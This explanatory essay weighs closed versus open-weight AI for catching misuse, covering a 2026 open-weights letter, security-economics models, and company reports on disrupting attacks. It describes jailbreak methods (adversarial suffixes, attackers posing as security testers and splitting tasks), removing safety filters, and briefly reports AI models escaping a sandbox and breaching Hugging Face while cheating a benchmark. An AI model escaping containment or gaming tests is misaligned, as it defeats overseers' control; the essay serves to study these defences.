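# Who should find and fix the misuse of AI: a few closed companies or a wide community

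## The dispute and the terms it uses

People misuse an AI model when they deliberately use it to cause harm, such as breaking into computers, running scams, making sexual images of someone without their consent, or getting help with a weapon. How the developer released the model partly determines whether anyone notices the misuse and what they can do about it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. One camp would leave countering misuse mainly to the few companies that keep their models closed and monitor how customers use them. The other expects a wide community with open access to find more problems and build better defences, and does not want to depend on a few firms for either. One worry about open access is that people who mean harm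 can also download the model.

### The letter and the reply

Both camps set out their case in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other firms signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later.

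Most of the letter concerns competition and economic growth, but two paragraphs address safety. The signatories write that closed models can be breached or misused, or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating advanced AI behind a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". They argue that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, which are measures in or around a model that limit misuse. They also argue that defenders need models comparable in strength to those of attackers, who will use advanced AI in any case. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they do not think this justifies a prohibition.

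Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign the letter. Three days later it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban". Revell (2026) reported this denial the next day in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing against misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with much of the letter. He disagrees with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least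 as likely, and his main example is biology. He proposes mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The letter and Amodei's reply conflict less than the quarrel around them suggests. The signatories claim that open weights *allow* many people to find problems and build safeguards, and that AI safety *may* depend on this. Amodei denies that open weights *necessarily* make the work easier, and these claims can both be true. The letter's backers also don't want to eliminate closed models. When Nvidia launched an alliance for open and secure AI on the day of Amodei's reply, it wrote that the world needs both kinds. The two sides still disagree about how much the wider community contributes and how much attackers gain, and both have a financial stake in the answer.

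The dispute was still unsettled in October, when Anthropic released a report arguing that GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks, largely because anyone can download and modify it. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) described a renewed fight between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

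### Where the argument began

The same disagreement accompanied the first good image generators in 2022. Google had built Imagen, which turns a written description into a photorealistic picture. Google Research's project page, *Imagen*, cited "potential risks of misuse" as a reason to release neither the code nor a public demonstration. It also reported that small internal tests had found social biases, including tendencies to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The team hoped to find a way to release Imagen later that would balance the value of outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access. Until then, nobody outside Google could run Imagen to check those findings or add to them.

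Stability AI, a London start-up, instead released its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, openly. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) dates the release of the code and weights to 22 August 2022 and notes that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company's safeguards were a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a classifier, switched on by default, that removed undesirable images. Users could readily adjust the classifier, and the company asked the community for ideas on how to improve it.

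Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended this as a question of who should hold power. That month he told Parmy Olson, in an interview for a Bloomberg column carried by the Taipei Times, that "self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not determine control of such models. He said that several thousand developers and supporters had deliberated on a chat forum about when it would be safe to release the tool, and that he expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions. In the autumn he made the point more sharply. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as preferring to trust the community over a "centralized, unelected entity". The remark is taken from a conversation with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which appeared online on 23 October as Scale AI's *Democratizing AI, Stable Diffusion & Generative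 Models* (2022).

By the following May, Mostaque's argument had shifted. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario*, reports him telling the BBC that "there shouldn't have to be a need for trust", since people can criticise a developer who builds in the open. Trusting the community means expecting its members to behave well, whereas doing without trust means that outsiders can check the developer's work, which they can do even if some of them behave badly. Mostaque also argued that people in Vietnam know best what they need from a model and should be able to build it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, record this argument but caution that open sharing also lets in malicious users and that controls are hard to enforce.

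Later events supported both the caution and part of the hope. Stability AI counted more than 200,000 downloads of the code by October 2022, according to a New York Times figure reproduced in the university blog post *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I*. If Mostaque's 99 per cent was right, about 2,000 people had other intentions, and any of them could pass on a modified version. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the terms of use were effectively unenforceable, users who downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier, and derivatives of the model became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let users adapt an image model to a particular subject from three to five reference pictures. But the training data was also public, so outside researchers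 could examine it, and they found that it contained pornography and child sexual abuse material. By then, no one had the means to withdraw the copies of the model already in circulation.

### Open, closed and the steps between

Weights are the numerical values, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a description, into an output, such as an image. Someone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture, the code that specifies its structure, can write the remaining software needed to run it. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code secret, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source". Meta, for example, called Llama 2 open source, although its licence barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users.

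Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several degrees of access, which Seger and colleagues set out following earlier work by Irene Solaiman:

| Degree of access | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer watch use and stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Published results only | Imagen in 2022 | There is no outside use |
| Hosted service | Answers to queries, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-4, Claude | Yes |
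| Gated download | Weights, for approved people | Meta's first LLaMA, before its leak | Only through the terms of approval |
| Open-weight | Weights, for anyone | Stable Diffusion, Llama 3.1 | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training code and data, for anyone | GPT-J | No |

A model can move down this table without its developer's consent. Meta approved researchers' access to LLaMA's weights case by case, but within a week someone had leaked the weights to the public internet. A leaked model can't move back up the table, because nobody can recall the copies.

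Someone who is allowed to download a model may also be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, even in compressed form, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, about $200,000 of hardware. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate it) ran on a personal computer. Renting machines in the cloud lowers the entry price. The cost hampers a university group as much as a criminal one, so the "wide community" around a very large open-weight model is smaller than the word "anyone" implies.

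Which safeguards can work depends on how much access users have to the model. Filters on inputs and outputs, rate limits, and checks on account holders all operate outside the model. A host can apply all of these and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, can block a user at any time. The host can also see customers' sensitive material, which raises worries about surveillance, and can change the model without notice. On a downloaded copy, these safeguards are optional. For example, a user could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

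Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These safeguards are included when someone downloads the model, but they can be undone by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, and an attacker might use it to remove the refusals. Some companies also offer fine-tuning on closed models, but they can inspect the examples a customer supplies before running the training.

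### Three kinds of problem

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from the word "vulnerability". In one paragraph of the July letter, defenders use open models to find and repair vulnerabilities while fending off cyberattacks. There, the word most naturally means holes in ordinary software. In the next paragraph, researchers examine the models' behaviour and identify vulnerabilities, which must mean weaknesses in the models themselves. Amodei's reply similarly groups two problems under a single "secondary concern", which covers both people who misuse models for attacks and models with serious alignment problems, meaning those that pursue things their developers did not intend. Separating misuse, model flaws and software vulnerabilities is helpful because different people are in a position to find each.

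If a customer asks Claude for help with hacking or a biological weapon, Anthropic's automated systems screen the request, and the company can shut down the account. Nobody outside the company sees the request, so Anthropic, as the model's host, is best placed to notice the misuse. If the same person runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no host has a record. The first to learn of the misuse may be the woman whose face appears in a fake video, or the people who run the website where someone posts it.

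A model flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that permits harmful behaviour, and outsiders can have the advantage in finding one. In 2023 Andy Zou and three co-authors found a way to generate strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, reliably made language models comply. They searched for the strings automatically, using the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Seger and colleagues consider this a drawback of openness, since publishing one model exposed weaknesses in others. It equally supports the signatories' case, because people outside the companies uncovered a flaw that affected several closed models. Which reading is right depends on whether the companies could fix the flaw faster than attackers could exploit it.

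Software vulnerabilities lie outside the AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed testing environment), exploited a zero-day vulnerability (one for which defenders have no fix yet) and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios reported that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark. No person had set out to harm Hugging Face, so this was not misuse in the strict sense. Inspecting a model's weights would not have revealed the vulnerability. The people who maintain or run the software are best placed to find such vulnerabilities, perhaps with an AI model's help.

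One attack can involve misuse, a flaw in the model and a flaw in other software. Suppose a criminal gets past a model's refusals with a trick, has the model write an exploit, and uses it on an unpatched server. Only the company hosting the model can close the account, only the developer can retrain the model, and only the server's owner can install a patch.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

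Whether open or closed AI is safer is too broad a question to test until it is split into narrower ones: who sees the problem, who can devise a fix, how far the fix reaches, and what attackers gain from access.

Supporters of closed companies expect the companies that host the models to catch misuse that outsiders would have missed, while supporters of openness expect outsiders to catch flaws that the developer overlooked or kept quiet about. Records of who found what can help test both predictions. So can details of the access each finder needed, since some outside discoveries require the model's weights and others only an ordinary account.

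People who find a problem in an AI model may not be able to fix it. The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, where transparency has often proved more secure than secrecy. Seger and colleagues doubt that the comparison applies to AI. They argue that research into a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and resources, and that the fixes are often neither straightforward nor easy to implement. The useful evidence here is how many safeguards built by outside teams hold up under attack, compared with those developers have built themselves.

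A fix then has to reach the affected systems. A company that fixes its hosted model can cover every customer of that service at once, but this does nothing for anyone else's model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fixed version. Users don't have to switch to it, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one. Software patches have a similar problem no matter who finds the flaw, because each owner has to install them.

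Any gains from access must be weighed against the help it gives attackers. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that the eight most capable models on one leading ranking were all closed, with open models only a few months behind, so defenders who can use the closed ones have at most a short head start. Amodei and the signatories both say that evidence should decide how to treat open models, but they differ on when it is needed. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release, since weights that turn out to be dangerous cannot be withdrawn.

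## When openness helps defenders more than attackers

The July letter's safety argument draws on two older fields, cryptography and open-source software. Each field has a famous maxim in favour of openness, and people often cite both maxims to support more than their authors claimed.

### Two maxims

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should assume that everything else is public. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. An army can replace a lost key far faster than it can replace the whole system.

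Petitcolas notes, on a page about Kerckhoffs's original article, that designers need only treat a cipher's method as public while they create it. Kerckhoffs did not tell anyone to publish, so a government can follow his principle and still keep its cipher secret.

Both camps can therefore cite him. A company would break the principle if its safety plan relied on nobody ever stealing its weights, because it can't change a leaked model's weights the way an army changes a key. But the principle also requires a key, something small that the enemy still lacks after stealing the machine. Account checks serve roughly as the key for a hosted model, but an open-weight model has no equivalent.

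The software maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux, the open-source operating system. Raymond named it Linus's law in *Release Early, Release Often*. In his more careful formal version, if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond thought this worked because each new user stresses the program in a new way and brings different tools, and because people hunting bugs hardly need to coordinate with one another, only with whoever leads the project.

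Raymond was writing about bugs in general and made no claim about attackers, who can read the code too, or about code that nobody reads. Heartbleed, a hole in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, sat in public code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within a few days of each other, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) recount in *Taking Stock*. Torvalds also corrected Raymond's first draft, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

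### Why the advantages can cancel out

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worked out what happens when openness helps attackers find bugs as much as it helps defenders. His model, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from how testing improves a large program.

If a bug causes a failure ε times per hour of random testing, the chance that testers have not found it after t hours is e^(−εt), so on average it adds ε·e^(−εt) to the program's remaining failure rate. Frequent bugs add little because testers have already removed them, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever occur. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with ε near 1/t. For example, after 10,000 hours of testing, most come from bugs that occur about once in 10,000 hours.

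To get the total, one needs to know how many bugs there are at each rate. Earlier work by Anderson with Robert Brady and Robin Ball suggested that in a large, well-tested program their density is about K/ε, where K is a constant that reflects how good the code was to begin with. Adding up the contributions then gives

∫ (K/ε) · ε · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. This fits the slow improvement that engineers have observed in big systems since a study of IBM mainframes in the 1980s.

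Now close the system, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Testers' t hours achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved in the open. For anyone who still had full access, the remaining failure rate would be K/(t/λ), which is λ times worse. But attackers don't have full access either, and they work λ times more slowly. They meet a rate of

(1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t,

which is what they would have met in the open system.

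With K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 10, attackers of the open system succeed about once in 10,000 hours of trying. In the closed system, 10,000 hours of testing are only as effective as 1,000 hours in the open one, so an attacker with the source code would succeed about once in 1,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs ten times as long, which is the same 10,000 hours as in the open system.

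Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that openness can still make a difference in practice, though some readers took his result to mean that it doesn't. He compared the result to a theorem that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue in ideal conditions. In practice, small differences in auction rules meant that some European governments made fortunes from selling mobile-phone spectrum while others made very little. Such a theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. Anderson's result assumes many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix at once. The table varies the example to show what happens when the two sides are no longer equal.

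| Case | Testing, in hours at full access | Attackers' handicap | Hours of attack per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| Closed to testers and attackers alike | 1,000 | 10 times slower | 10,000 |
| Closed to attackers only | 10,000 | 10 times slower | 100,000 |
| Open, with five times the testing | 50,000 | None | 50,000 |
| Open, five times the testing, a tenth of copies unfixed | 50,000, on fixed copies | None | About 1,000 |

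A closed company has the greatest advantage when its own staff do all the testing with full access and only attackers are handicapped. Anderson expected this advantage to fade in commercial software. A few dozen employees test a product for months, then tens of thousands of outsiders try it, and their combined effort soon exceeds the employees' even if each employee is a hundred times as efficient. A closed AI company keeps more of the advantage if its staff keep testing seriously after launch.

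Openness helps defenders more than attackers if it attracts enough extra testing. Five times as much testing would make attackers work five times as long. But the extra testers may not come. Anderson pointed out that security depends on how much scrutiny code gets, and that volunteers mostly fix what irritates them. He doubted that they would give Linux's smartcard drivers as much attention as a hostile government might. On the other hand, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so by the formula it should have been that much more reliable, yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux had made up the gap through better code, more effective testing or both.

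The gain from extra testing is easily lost when fixes reach only some copies. A published fix shows attackers where the hole was, so unfixed copies become easier to break than before. Suppose that a tenth of copies stay unfixed and that each takes 100 hours of attack to break. The average rate is then 0.1 × 1/100 + 0.9 × 1/50,000, or about one success in 1,000 hours, ten times the closed system's rate. On these numbers, the open system stays safer only if fewer than about one copy in 125 goes unfixed. Closed software that customers install themselves has the same weakness, but a hosted service mostly avoids it.

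Anderson's assumption that flaws are independent is also doubtful for AI models. The strings that Zou and his co-authors found in 2023 worked on several models from different companies. Anderson had seen something similar in the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders had examined them in about 20 years, but after the first attacks were published in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. When flaws are related like this, the first look inside a system can help an attacker far more than the formula implies.

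### How often two people find the same bug

Fixing a bug prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In an extreme example from Anderson, a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand.

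Real bugs are less scattered than that. A 2017 study by the think tank RAND followed a private stock of zero-day vulnerabilities and found that outsiders had discovered 5.7 per cent of them after a year. CyberScoop reports that the rate was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, a conventional deadline for a vendor to produce a fix, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put the overall rediscovery rate at 12.7 per cent, with a range from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for its Android system. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the first report.

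These figures measure different things. RAND studied vulnerabilities whose holders wanted to keep them secret, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the set was small and may not be typical. Herr's team counted bugs reported to vendors, often for a reward, and reward hunters tend to search the same places. Neither study directly measures how often criminals find bugs that honest researchers have already found.

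If the rate is as low as RAND's, disclosure may gain little. Suppose defenders find, fix and announce 100 holes. Other people would have found about six of them within a year, but the announcement points attackers to all 100. Eric Rescorla made this argument in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* in 2004. If bugs are plentiful and unrelated, patching hardly makes software harder to attack, but disclosure makes any unpatched copies trivial to attack, so finding and disclosing holes may do net harm.

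Openness can help defenders partly because the risk from an unfixed vulnerability accumulates, and the ones RAND studied stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. The supply of bugs may also run down. Ozment found evidence that people were discovering vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system at a falling rate. Anderson's team also had long experience of vendors that kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. One spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Rescorla replied that nobody had good data showing that embarrassment makes software more secure. His argument is still a serious objection to publishing a vulnerability before a fix is ready, but it is a weaker objection to repairing one quietly.

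AI has since made bug reports more frequent and duplicates more common. In April, Willison (2026) quoted a comment by Willy Tarreau, a developer on the Linux kernel's security list, who said reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Tarreau said that most were now correct, and that different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had "never happened before". Bagnall (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maybe a third of valid security bugs at Samba, an open-source file-sharing project, are now reported more than once. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes a Linux flaw that two researchers reported independently, nine hours apart.

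All of these people reported bugs rather than exploiting them, but an attacker with similar tools will probably find many of the same ones. That makes it more valuable to fix a bug and less valuable to keep it secret. Torvalds drew this conclusion in May 2026, in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes. He called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" and objected to handling them on a private list. jefftk favours very short embargoes, the periods when people who know of a flaw agree not to disclose it. But Bagnall adds that AI also makes it easier to turn a published patch into a working attack, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

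Attackers have not yet exploited AI-found bugs unusually often. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. In the same period, about 23 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited came under attack on or before the day of disclosure, so secrecy had not prevented those attacks.

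The flood of reports has also undercut Torvalds's remark that finding a bug is harder than fixing it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* that the shortage is now of people to check reports and to review and ship patches. This shortage is worst in open-source projects, since AI can increase the number of reports but not the number of maintainers. Having more people look for bugs helps little if the same few volunteers must handle all their reports.

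### When the knowledge has no patch

Most software bugs can be fixed, but much of the misuse that AI makes possible cannot, and people who apply lessons from software to AI can easily miss this difference. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Other developers responded with arguments from computer security that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

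Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that such arguments often make sense for software but deny that they automatically carry over to AI. Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it, so it helps most in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer releases. A new insight helps experts, working code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

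Like attackers, defenders benefit from openness if the knowledge is new to them and they can apply it. Their benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. A remedy existed, but it required giving up master keys and changing the locks by hand.

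Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publication, that someone else will soon release the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That question is in tension with judging each release by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is a fair measure of a single release, but a poor guide to whether a series of releases was wise. If a dozen developers each release a model slightly stronger than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release added little.

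The factors give different answers for a software bug, faked intimate images and a pathogen.

| | Software bug | Faked intimate images | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, and more so with AI | Yes, from models already in circulation | A few states might; most people would not |
| Can they use it? | Easily, once someone has written the exploit | Easily, with a few photographs | Only with laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
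| Does openness help defenders? | Yes, they can see what to repair | Somewhat, with detection and with auditing training data | Sometimes, in designing treatments |
| Is there a remedy? | Usually, within weeks | Only in part | For some pathogens |
| How easily does it spread? | Often by automatic update | Site by site | Through factories, clinics and public consent |

For the software bug, nearly every answer supports disclosure once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. The main exception is when a system's owner is slow to install the patch.

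Faked images are harder to judge. The closest case in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes might help, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real ones. Forgers can also train their software to evade a detector. Grover is a fake news generator built to study the threat. Its developers found that the articles that slipped past its detector were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many new examples.

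Fake intimate images are even harder to defend against, because they can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake. Detection helps only if it leads a website to remove the image or the police to find whoever made it, and access to the generator's weights does little to help the victim. Withholding one more generator would also do little, since capable ones are already in circulation. The early open releases did more harm in this area than releasing a similar model would do today.

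### Does attack outrun defence in biology?

In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models might quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines.

His claim that biological defences spread slowly is well supported. The first covid-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began, but making enough of them and vaccinating people took much longer. Shevlane and Dafoe add that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. Knowing how to make a weapon may not help much in defending against it. They observe that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. But where scientists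 can develop a treatment in reasonable time, publication may be the better choice, so the balance between attack and defence depends on the pathogen.

The strongest reply is that published knowledge is seldom enough for an attack. Someone who wants to release a virus also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and a person with all of these may not need the model. If few people both need the model's help and can use it, an open release adds little danger, however long vaccines take.

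That reply is more convincing for scientific papers than for capable AI models. Unlike a paper, a model can answer questions and explain why an experiment failed, so it may supply some of the skill that the reader lacks and help a wider group of people. Amodei's claim is about models good enough to do this. The reply therefore holds for weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve.

Defenders could also prepare without first identifying the virus, for instance by stockpiling masks and improving ventilation. This would narrow the gap between attack and defence that worries Amodei, but it would do little to strengthen the case for open weights, because these measures don't require a model capable of designing a pathogen. Vaccine researchers might well need such a model, but a developer could check their identity and purpose and give them access without releasing the weights to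 everyone.

The argument applies only to open-weight models with the dangerous capability, and Anthropic points to its research with AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. The tests Amodei proposes can measure how much a model helps someone attempting dangerous laboratory work, but his argument also depends on how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which the tests can't measure.

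## How a company finds and stops misuse of its own model

Anyone who uses a closed model in an attack has to send each instruction to the company that hosts the model. In mid-September 2025, this let Anthropic catch a spying operation while it was under way. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

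### From the first alarm to the ban

The group first had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent individually, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and exploring the victim's network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

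The refusals had failed, but the group's sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type. Anthropic could see this because it had records of the requests and the accounts behind them. A victim's security team might have noticed one break-in, but it could not have known that the same group was using the same tool against some 30 organisations.

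Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Linking accounts depends on details that the host has and outsiders mostly lack, such as sign-up records, network addresses and instructions repeated across accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT. Copying a model this way harms its owner more than the public, but scammers and propagandists can also open new accounts to replace banned ones.

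Anthropic also told the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the organisations under attack. It could identify those organisations because the attackers had to tell Claude whom to attack. It also improved the classifiers that look for hacking and began work on systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. An outsider could write an equally good detection rule but would have no traffic to run it on.

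The bans did not remove the access the group had already gained, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed it to other teams, who would no longer need Claude to get in. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took to notice it. Claude's errors gave some protection, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. This is not a reliable safeguard, since better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

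### The reports of 2026

By the following year, other attackers were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political and related organisations and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware and rewrite it until the products no longer did.

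Monitoring has a clearer advantage against propaganda. The company hosting a model may see someone planning a campaign, whereas a social network usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account and identified the operator as a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had responded to the ones Anthropic examined.

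OpenAI reports on smaller batches of cases. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. In August the company closed accounts belonging to a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) later that month.

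OpenAI's October report shows that an operation can last a long time before anyone exposes it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes seven fake journalists whose operators, apparently in Iran, used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the fake journalists' names in roughly a dozen outlets. The earliest dated from July 2025, about 15 months before the report.

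Google sees more than its own model's traffic, because it also investigates break-ins for clients and checks apps on Android phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits. Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans as its defences for Gemini. A later Google report suggests that bans may often come too late. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. A ten-day investigation can only limit the damage from such an attack and prevent the next one. SecurityBrief adds that Google disabled accounts in several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its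 models' safeguards.

### Filters on requests and answers

Companies use classifiers to stop misuse as it happens, because investigators are too slow. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores text for signs of a particular harm. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the main model is still generating it, and can cut it off partway.

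In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested this method extensively. They started with a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask about, focused on chemical weapons and similar dangers. A language model used the list to write many artificial requests and answers, both harmless and harmful, and the team varied these with different languages and known evasion tricks. The team then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check users' requests and one to check the model's answers. When a new danger appears, the company can amend the list and generate new examples.

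The team invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten such questions, and none got full answers to all ten. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The team built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

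A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because some attacks had produced answers that looked harmless on their own. It also cuts computing costs by screening in two stages. The first check takes very little extra computation because it uses internal activity the main model already produces, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier.

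| | No classifiers | Practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% of automated attempts | 4.4% of automated attempts | One serious weakness in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | None | 23.7% | About 1% |

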